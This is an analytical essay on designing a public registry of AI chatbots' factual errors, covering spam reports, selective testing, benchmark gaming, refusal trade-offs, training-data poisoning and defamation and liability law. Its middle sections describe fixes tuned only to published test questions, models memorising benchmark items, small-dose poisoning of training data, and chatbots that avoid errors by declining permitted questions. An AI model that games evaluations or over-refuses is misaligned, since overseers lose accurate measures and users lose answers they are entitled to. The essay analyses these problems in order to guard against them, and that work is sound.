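The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, paid for reports of security bugs until early 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). People had generated many of the others with AI tools and submitted them unchecked.

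Stenberg tried milder defences first, as the open-source news site LWN reports. A new form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming deterred some people, but not enough. Stenberg closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

In March, curl began taking reports again through the bounty platform HackerOne, without paying for them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the junk had stopped by April and that 15 to 16 per cent of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same as in 2024. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. For every 100 the team received then, about 95 of them worthless, it now received 200, including about 170 that were not vulnerabilities. More of those 170 described ordinary bugs worth fixing, but someone had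 to read them all. By May the team was receiving more than one long, detailed report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

The end of payments may not explain the better quality. AI tools improved over the same months, and people from more than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

Google continued to pay for bugs in its open-source software, with rewards from $100 to $31,337, and had a worse experience. In March it began to require stronger proof for some rewards, such as a reproduction of the bug (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). This was not enough, and on 1 October Google suspended most of the programme until 2027, blaming automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). The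 two cases suggest that paying for reports attracts invalid ones, but they are too few and too different to prove it.

A registry of factual errors would also be easy to flood with accurate reports. A script could ask a chatbot 10,000 obscure questions and find hundreds of real errors that matter to nobody. Checking that each report is valid would not keep them out. The registry could give credit only for a confirmed class of error, so that 300 fake references from one model on one topic would earn the same credit as a single well-tested report.

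Reporter reputation would help if it limited how many reports a new account could submit, since people who are banned can open another account. A newcomer might be allowed two unreviewed reports at a time, and more once the registry had confirmed some. This would not affect a pharmacist with one fake reference to report. It would slow down a spammer with one account, but not one with a hundred, so the registry would also need an automatic first check. Bounty platforms are moving toward AI filters and stricter vetting of reporters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. For invented references, the first check could be a catalogue search, with a person reviewing any reference the search doesn't find.

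### Choosing which runs to report

A reporter can also mislead people with accurate data. Suppose the fake medical article appears in a share p of a chatbot's answers. Someone who keeps asking until it appears, and then reports one failure in however many runs that took, will on average report a rate of:

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p)

If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, a reporter who chooses when to stop testing can report an average rate of about 16 per cent. This exaggerates the problem threefold, even though the reporter discloses every run.

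Choosing difficult test cases can be legitimate, but the results are easy to misuse. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* includes safety tests that the company built around cases its earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use. A competitor could quote the rates and omit the warning.

Reporters should fix their questions and number of runs in advance and submit every answer. A reporter could still experiment privately and then register only the questions the model is likely to get wrong. The registry should therefore do its own fresh runs to confirm an error, and publish the failure rate from those runs instead of the reporter's.

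### Complaints with a political or commercial motive

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the ranking as a deceptive statement and asked the companies for internal records. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion that no reference work can disprove. The people running a registry would be taking a political side if they listed it as a factual failure, but if they refused, they might have to defend the decision to a powerful official.

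Commercial pressure is usually less visible. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal found that people had used false copyright claims to get Google to remove links to unflattering articles. After a review, Google restored more than 52,000 links that it decided it had wrongly removed. A manufacturer could similarly report a chatbot's accurate account of a product recall as a factual failure, hoping the developer would suppress the answer to be safe.

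The registry could ask reporters to declare any interest in the outcome, though the worst offenders would lie. Accepting only claims that anyone can check against public evidence is safer, because the reporter's motive then matters much less.

Even when every report is true, reporters' motives can affect which errors reach the registry. A rival company could send 50 genuine reports about ExampleChat and none about its own product. To prevent this, registry staff could ask all the major chatbots the same questions before publishing an entry, so that the rival's failures would appear beside ExampleChat's.

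### Fixes that cover only the published questions

A developer can make a registry entry look fixed by training its model on the questions in that entry. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small open model on reworded questions from well-known tests, and it scored about as well on them as GPT-4, then the leading model. The usual filters missed the reworded questions because they look for close copies of test questions in training data.

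It is harder to tell how often this happens. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match those in a popular public test. Some models did up to about 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop. Memorisation doesn't require bad faith, since a published question can end up in training data by accident.

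The usual defence is to keep some questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, now bases 60 per cent of its main index on private test sets or questions with withheld answers. Its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has a public and a private part. When the test came out in October 2026, scores on the two parts differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The company had selected the public part to give matching results, so the small gap does not show that developers avoid gaming public questions. But it provides a baseline, so if a later model does much better on the public part, something has probably gone wrong.

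For each entry, a registry could publish six wordings of a question and keep six more secret. Suppose that after a fix, the chatbot invents no articles in 300 runs of the published wordings but invents some in 12 of 300 runs of the hidden ones. If the fix had worked equally well on both sets, there would be only about a 0.02 per cent chance of all 12 failures falling in the hidden set. The registry could then describe the error as fixed only for the published wordings.

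To test a chatbot on the developer's servers, the registry has to send its hidden questions to the developer, who could find them in its logs. Using ordinary accounts and replacing the questions regularly would make this harder. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and Artificial Analysis had to revise some ambiguous or erroneous ones for the October version. Publishing each set once it is retired would at least let outsiders find mistakes later.

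### Narrower promises and "expected" errors

If the registry judges errors against the model card, a developer can avoid entries by rewriting the card, which is much easier than improving the model. Even a sincere disclaimer could have this effect. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it reported that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health, and stated that the new product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That is sensible advice to patients, but if it also kept medical errors out of a registry, the registry would omit one of the subjects on which people most need warnings.

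Cattell and colleagues would deal with this by extending a card to cover any sufficiently common use. It would be simpler to list the error anyway and record in a separate field that the developer advises against that use. The registry should also keep a copy of the card from the day of the report, so that a developer can't excuse an old failure by rewording the card later. The registry would then count the new warning that followed the DEF CON trial as a response to the report about invented laws, but not as a fix.

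Developers could also deflect a report by calling the error "expected", as several companies in the survey by Piao and colleagues already did for AI problems. The registry could accept this answer only if the developer states the error rate it expects. Suppose the developer says it expects its chatbot to invent a reference in 1 per cent of answers. Three or more failures in 60 runs would then occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the tester's result is good evidence that the true rate is higher. If the developer states 5 per cent instead, three or more failures would occur 58 per cent of the time, so the same result would be unsurprising.

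A developer can excuse an error by stating a high error rate, but customers will see that rate too. This discourages the tactic only if customers compare rates and some competitor can honestly offer a lower one.

### Fewer errors because of fewer answers

The easiest way for a model to avoid false statements is to answer fewer questions. Most current tests discourage this. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A registry that counted only false answers would have the opposite fault of rewarding refusals.

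The table below adds two newer models to the earlier SimpleQA comparison. The SimpleQA figures come from Kalai and colleagues, and the newer models' figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. GPT-6 Astra got 63 per cent of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, so it got about 19 per cent of all questions wrong (0.51 × 37).

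| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | 63% | about 19% | about 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | 50% | about 8% | about 42% |

Gemini 4 Argon made less than half as many errors as GPT-6 Astra but gave fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, on which the two were almost equal, at 42 and 43. In the October version of the test, three different models had the best accuracy, hallucination rate and net score.

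The balance can also shift between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A registry that listed only errors would make the newer version look worse, even though it gives users more correct answers.

A model is often right to decline to answer, so the registry has to distinguish useful caution from evasion. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each test question how confident the model should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

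Readers can use the same arithmetic to judge a fix. Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on 300 questions about drug interactions before and after a change, with these hypothetical results.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 270 | 15 | 15 |
| After the change | 180 | 3 | 117 |

The chatbot has given up 90 right answers to avoid 12 wrong ones. A registry that showed only wrong answers would record an 80 per cent fall, which would look excellent. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, which corresponds to requiring about 88 per cent confidence before answering. That may well be a good trade-off for drug interactions, but it would be a poor one for football results.

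People will disagree about the correct penalty, so the registry should publish all three counts. Testers already face this choice when safety filters block questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One included answers from an older model that answered in its place when Fable 5 was blocked, and the other counted every refusal as a failure.

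### Why a careful developer can look worse

In 1996 Amy Edmondson published a study of medication errors in hospital units. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She reasoned that nurses in those units felt safer admitting mistakes, so more mistakes came to light.

An AI developer could look better in a registry by not searching for failures. Anthropic disclosed that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer while unsure of it. Finding such cases requires a deliberate search. A company that never searched would have none to disclose, and readers comparing the two companies' reports could easily conclude that its model was more honest than Claude Opus 5.

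Common sampling rules remove part of this penalty. If an outside body puts the same questions to every chatbot the same number of times, a developer gains nothing by not looking for errors. Hiding the questions keeps the comparison fair, for the reasons given earlier. Reporter reputation helps little here, since the developer's own staff find these errors. A shared test covers only the errors its designers thought of, and a developer that finds others by searching its own product needs some reason to publish them.

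The registry could measure how many of the errors that outsiders find were already on the developer's list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by counting how many fish in a second catch were tagged in the first.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of error the developer listed | 200 | 20 |
| Classes that outsiders found later | 50 | 50 |
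| Of those, already on the developer's list | 40 | 4 |
| Share already listed | 80% | 8% |
| Estimated total | 200 × 50 / 40 = 250 | 20 × 50 / 4 = 250 |

A simple count makes developer A look ten times worse. The estimate suggests that both chatbots have about 250 classes of error and that A has told its users about most of them, so a buyer would have good reason to prefer A.

The overlap between a developer's registry and outsiders' findings gives a reliable estimate of the total number of errors only if outsiders search independently of the developer. Both will find the obvious errors first, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. A developer could inflate the overlap further by listing vague entries such as "may invent references", which would match any invented reference an outsider found. An entry should therefore count as a match only if it would have helped a user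 recognise the particular error.

Outside verification also has to cover the product that people use. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta had released ranked far lower. A registry that tested only what developers sent it could likewise publish results for a version the public doesn't use.

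### How a list of false statements could spread them

A registry of false statements has to repeat them, at least in part. This is especially awkward for an invented article, because no genuine page for it exists. Someone who searches for the title may find only the registry, and a chatbot that searches the web may find an author, title and journal formatted like a real reference.

AI tools that summarise all the fields of a withdrawn CVE record together tend to describe a live vulnerability, because most of the fields still describe one. When a numbering authority withdraws a record, it usually replaces the description with a sentence saying so. But according to Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs*, the title, severity score and list of affected versions often remain in vulnerability databases.

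Open WebUI, which makes software for running chatbots, found websites still presenting rejected or withdrawn records about its product as real flaws. An entry on BaseFortify was marked "Rejected" but still had a severity score of 7.7 out of 10 and an AI-generated summary of how attackers could exploit the supposed flaw. On another site, Vulners, the summary of a withdrawn record included advice to upgrade to a patched version, although no patch existed because there had been nothing to fix. Open WebUI has an interest in getting such claims removed, but anyone can compare the summaries with the official records.

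The false information can then spread further, because one tool may treat another's summary as independent confirmation. Corrections may not spread as far. In *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine*, the security blogger Jericho describes automated news accounts that attached invented or wrong CVE numbers to vulnerabilities, including one supposedly in the Apache web server. Jericho told several of the accounts about the errors and got no reply. Chatbots could invent registry identifiers just as easily, so the registry's website should make clear when a number was never issued.

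Registry entries could also influence models more slowly, by entering their training data. In 2025 Daniel Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors. Registry entries would probably have a weaker effect, because a registry would label false claims as false, whereas the articles in the study presented misinformation as true. But the label can disappear when someone copies only the titles into a spreadsheet or web page.

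It would be better to keep the registry's pages public and make them hard to misread. If the registry hid them from search engines and AI companies' web crawlers, a pharmacist who searched for the fake article wouldn't find the warning. Each heading could say "No such article exists" before giving the title. The registry could also add a distinctive string of characters to every page so that developers can filter the pages out of training data, as the creators of some AI tests do. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation, though they have good reason not to train on known falsehoods.

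Open WebUI recommends that AI tools read a record's status before they summarise anything else, and that databases put the status in its own field, where software can find it. A registry of factual errors would also need this to correct its own mistakes. Suppose it lists an article as invented, and a librarian then finds the article in an old journal that nobody had digitised. If the registry only adds a note to the description, AI tools may keep describing a real article as fake. The registry should change the status to "withdrawn", remove the type of failure and the failure rate from the current record, and keep the old version in a separate history.

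## Court cases and the legal cost of admitting errors

A registry entry that warns a pharmacist could also help a lawyer suing the developer. Courts have decided only a few cases about false statements by AI products, and none of the main ones depended on a public list of errors. But several dealt with warnings, complaints and corrections, which raise many of the same questions.

### What a plaintiff could do with an entry

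In the invented registry entry, ExampleChat's developer received a private report about the fake medical article on 2 March and acknowledged it on 14 March. Suppose a pharmacist relies on the article in May and a patient falls ill. The patient's lawyer could use the entry to prove that the developer had known about the problem for two months.

The entry could also count as an admission. US courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true, but a company's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent uses them. A jury will therefore probably hear about an entry in which the developer reports that its model invented references in 12 of 300 runs. If an outside organisation wrote the entry, the opponent's lawyer may need other evidence that it is true, but can still use it to show that the developer had received a warning.

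The versions, dates and prompts in a registry entry would also help lawyers find plaintiffs and evidence. For example, lawyers could advertise for patients harmed while version 4.1 was in use and demand the test results behind the entry.

Developers also risk defamation claims when a registry entry repeats a chatbot's false accusation, because US law can treat a person who repeats a defamatory claim like the person who first made it. An entry that clearly labels the accusation as false gives the accused person little basis to sue. But copies of the entry may omit the label, so it would be safer to publish that the chatbot "falsely accused a private person of murder" and keep the name in a confidential file.

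### Walters v. OpenAI and the question of fault

In US defamation law, a private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A record of what a developer knew is therefore especially useful to public figures who sue.

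Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post, probably won't help developers much. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that the law does not cover text an AI product generates itself.

In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial, in the first major US ruling on fault. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the claim failed for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not proved fault, and there were no damages to recover.

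OpenAI's warnings helped it on the first point. Riehl had seen several disclaimers and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. On negligence, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's finding that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise, even the most careful developer could not offer a language model to the public. The court also relied on uncontested expert evidence that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors.

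This reasoning suggests that a general entry, such as "may invent accusations", would add little to a developer's legal risk. Specific entries are the ones readers can use, but they are riskier, because the definition of actual malice includes knowing that a particular statement is false.

Walters had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages. Eric Goldman's blog argues that the case was too weak for us to learn much from it, since Walters admitted he had suffered no loss. The decision also came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

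### Errors that continue after a complaint

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger case. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several AI Overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceiving customers. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses. The first overview cited four sources, two of which did not mention Wolf River. Depending on the search, Google dated the nonexistent lawsuit to 2022 or March 2024.

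Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix it", according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Yet a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim on 11 November. Google may have corrected the answers to some searches and missed others. In court, a partial fix could help Google by showing effort, but it could also show that Google knew the claim was false while people were still seeing it.

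The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. PPC Land reports $388,000 in documented cancellations, but Wolf River claims losses of $24.7 million in 2024 alone and total damages of $110 million to $210 million.

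In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google was liable.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google. Meta's AI had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says that Meta learned of this in August 2024 but that the false claims continued. He sued Meta in April 2025. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, then apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's fix had not solved the underlying problem. The two sides settled that August, with Starbuck becoming an adviser to Meta on its AI, so no court had to decide how much weight to give the apology as evidence.

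Google is still fighting Starbuck's case. Starbuck lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Starbuck had already posted publicly in December 2023 about false claims by Google's chatbot Bard, and a Google employee had tried to help without success. Google's legal department also received letters of complaint on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements.

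On 24 July, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage the court assumes that Starbuck's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win, so the judge did not find that Google defamed anyone. To win, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

In the opinion, Adams writes that the earlier complaint letters would be evidence of actual malice if they identified the same false claims and reached people at Google who could have corrected them but did nothing. The court has not seen the letters, so it does not know how specific they were. Refusing to retract a false statement or inventing sources can also support an inference of actual malice, so an attribution failure could strengthen a case about a false accusation.

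Starbuck will also have to prove what particular people at Google knew, because it is not enough that someone at the company had received a complaint. A registry that recorded which team reviewed each report would make this much easier. A cautious legal department might then keep complaints away from the engineers who could fix the errors.

Starbuck also cites as evidence alleged admissions by Google's AI that it had shown false claims about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this "sensational" theory of how to prove actual malice. Adams allowed the theory for now because the court could not rule it out before seeing any evidence.

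A chatbot's admission is weak evidence, because chatbots don't normally have access to company-wide usage records or evidence of what executives intended. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google also told the court Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Good records could settle much of this dispute. For example, logs showing that hardly anyone except Starbuck saw the statements would help Google.

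US courts have not agreed on how much disclaimers matter. Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers until there was evidence of what users had seen. In another case, a man in Illinois alleges that an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for several murders (Mealey's, *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues*, 2025). Google argues that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts (Mealey's, 2026). If courts accept that argument, developers will have much less to fear from defamation suits, whether or not they keep a registry.

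### Judgments outside the United States

A German court has rejected a similar argument. The two Munich publishers in the OECD's incident monitor sued Google after AI Overviews linked them to scams. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the system confused them with other companies. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google did not correct the false information after the publishers sent it a formal legal warning. A search on 10 February 2026 still returned a similar answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

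On 28 May the court held Google directly liable. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor of the broadcaster Deutsche Welle reports that the judges instead regarded the overview as a statement in its own right and found that it gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Each violation of the court's order can bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

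The Munich and Georgia courts reached different conclusions about disclaimers, but they also considered different readers. The Georgia court asked what a journalist who knew about ChatGPT's errors would have believed, while the Munich court considered people who had typed a company's name into a search engine.

In Germany, a plaintiff can get an order to stop a false claim without proving negligence or intent. Proof that the developer knew about the error therefore matters less, unless the plaintiff also seeks damages. But such an order is hard to obey, because a developer can't be sure that an error will never return. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg issued a similar order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that a campaign group received taxpayers' money.

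In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also found that a link to correct information did not excuse a wrong answer. Air Canada's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. This was wrong, although the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal decided that Moffatt had no reason to distrust one part of the website more than another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The claim was for negligence rather than defamation, and the case shows that an ordinary factual failure can make a company liable when a customer loses money by relying on it.

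### Personal data that a developer cannot correct

People in Europe can also complain about false statements under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can ask for a correction, and the company normally has a month to respond. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

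The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. In April 2024, it complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person but this would also block accurate information.

In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator about a worse error. ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as a convicted murderer of two of his children, and had included true details such as the number of his children and his home town. A later version of ChatGPT searched the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might still be inside the model and that a disclaimer does not make inaccurate data lawful. Neither regulator had announced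 a decision by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether either has since.

A registry could help or harm a developer in such a case. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, and a dated history of complaints and corrections would be useful evidence that the developer took reasonable steps. But marking an entry "cannot be fixed" comes close to admitting a breach. The GDPR protects only living people, so Wolf River, a company, could not use it. The law could cover the fake medical article if the chatbot named a real doctor as the author.

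### Liability for a defective answer

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and its rules will apply to products put on the market after that date. The directive makes manufacturers liable, even without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The harm can be death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, so a patient who became ill because of a chatbot's answer might have a claim. The directive would not help a company like Wolf River, because lost contracts and damaged reputations do not qualify by themselves.

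It is less clear whether a false answer makes the software defective. The directive's introduction says that information itself is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A US appeals court ruled similarly in 1991 on a mushroom guide, after two readers fell ill and needed liver transplants.

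A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the text of a book. The patient could reply that nobody wrote this text, and that software that invents medical articles is malfunctioning. The patient's argument seems stronger when the software invents an article than when it accurately copies poor advice from a website, because the invented article is the software's own error.

Since the directive does not require fault, an entry that proves what a developer knew would matter less than in a US defamation case. The entry could still help show that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. But a developer may not gain much by staying silent, because a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects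 they could have fixed with a software update.

### Repairs as evidence

A developer may worry that fixing an error will look like admitting it. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence reduces this risk, which might otherwise lead companies to delay repairs until after a trial. If a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use the change to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. But they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the change was possible if the company denies that.

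The invented history of the fake article illustrates the rule's limits. The developer marked the error as fixed in version 4.2 on 10 June, and it returned in version 5.0. A patient harmed in May could not use the June repair to prove negligence, but a patient harmed in September could, because the repair came before that injury. The second patient's lawyer could argue that the developer knew how to fix the error and let it come back.

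Many federal courts also apply the rule only to the repair, not to the investigation behind it. A judge might therefore exclude the words "fixed in 4.2" but admit the developer's finding of 12 failures in 300 runs. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's does not apply to strict product liability claims, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

### Why publishing may still be cheaper

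Errors that a developer keeps private can still come up in court. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. When the New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Documents that reach a court can also become public. In the Walters case, a legal clinic at New York University asked the court to open sealed parts of the record, and neither side objected, according to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025). Developers can usually keep communications with their lawyers private, but usually not the logs and test results themselves.

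Disclosing errors can also help a developer defend itself in court. In an earlier commentary for the US think tank AEI, Calvert argues that the Walters ruling encourages developers to disclose problems with their products. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users and could show its efforts to reduce errors. A registry showing that a developer corrected errors quickly would be further evidence of reasonable care. Courts could even come to expect one. Eric Goldman's blog notes that large developers effectively set the industry standard, so if most of them kept registries, a developer without one might look careless.

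Once a company has received a complaint, silence can be worse than a public entry. In both the Munich case and Starbuck's case against Google, the plaintiffs could point to letters they had sent, so they didn't need a registry to prove that Google had been warned. An entry showing that Google had investigated within days and corrected the error would probably have helped the company, though one marked "open" for six months would not have.

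Hospitals provide some evidence about how admitting errors affects legal costs. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The health system also offered compensation, which a registry would not.

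Many US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. In 2019, Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that these laws did not generally reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and increased it for doctors who didn't perform surgery. A patient may learn from an apology that something went wrong, and can then look for other evidence.

A registry entry can reduce a developer's expected legal costs even if it helps more victims win claims, because it also prevents injuries. In a hypothetical case, an error harms ten people a year and each successful claim costs the developer $100,000. Without an entry, one victim in ten discovers the cause and wins, so the expected cost is $100,000 a year. With an entry, three in ten win, but the warning prevents eight of the ten injuries, so the expected cost falls to $60,000 a year (2 × 0.3 × $100,000).

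But the entry also makes people the error has already harmed more likely to win in court. If there are 20 of them, this adds $400,000 to the developer's expected costs (20 × 0.2 × $100,000), which takes ten years of savings to recover. If there are only two, it adds $40,000, which takes one year. Publishing early is therefore much cheaper than publishing late. A developer that has hidden an error for years has a strong financial reason to keep hiding it, even though the public would benefit from knowing.

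### Laws that protect disclosures

Legislators could change this calculation by limiting how plaintiffs can use registry entries. US law already gives limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes, and it protects some other kinds of disclosure.

| Protection | What it does | What it costs in transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Stops most litigants from obtaining or using the analyses of errors that hospitals prepare for approved patient-safety organisations | The public can't see the analyses or which hospital made the error, though patients can still get their medical records |
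| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects companies from lawsuits for sharing signs of attacks, and defences against them, with each other and the government | The public can't obtain the shared information through records requests |
| Safe harbours for researchers | Companies promise not to sue people who test their products within agreed rules | Little, though the rules may delay publication or forbid some tests |
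| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 | Prevented most plaintiffs from using companies' public statements about the "millennium bug" in their computers as proof that those statements were true | Little for readers, but people who sued needed other evidence |

The patient-safety law probably encourages frank reports by keeping them confidential, but a registry under the same terms could not warn a pharmacist. The law also doesn't protect medical records, which a patient's lawyer can still obtain even if the hospital has given copies to a patient-safety organisation. A similar law for AI would presumably leave the original chatbot conversations open to discovery.

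The cybersecurity law covers technical threats, which do not include invented citations. It protects a company from liability for sharing information, but not for the security failure itself. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in 2025 before renewing it temporarily, so a developer might hesitate to rely on similar protection for a permanent registry.

Safe harbours for researchers reduce the risk for the person who finds an error but leave the developer just as liable for the harm, so they would give the developer's lawyers no reason to publish the finding.

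The 1998 law is the closest match for a public registry, because anyone could read the statements and the law limited only their use in court. It did not protect statements that a company knew were false. A version for AI could prevent plaintiffs from using a registry entry to prove that an error occurred, but still let them obtain the underlying logs and run their own tests.

Legislators would have to decide whether plaintiffs could use a registry entry to prove what the developer knew. Always allowing this would leave much of the legal risk in place, but if it were never allowed, a developer might publish an error and then ignore it. As a compromise, legislators could protect an entry for the first 90 days, while the developer investigates and warns users, and remove the protection if it does neither. It would also make sense to deny protection to a developer that deliberately leaves out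 errors its own staff have found.

Without a new law, careful wording can reduce developers' legal risk only a little. An entry can state that "the model cited nonexistent articles in 12 of 300 runs", which gives a pharmacist the important information without saying who was at fault. Adding "We should have caught this before release" would tell the pharmacist nothing they need, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want to read it to a jury.
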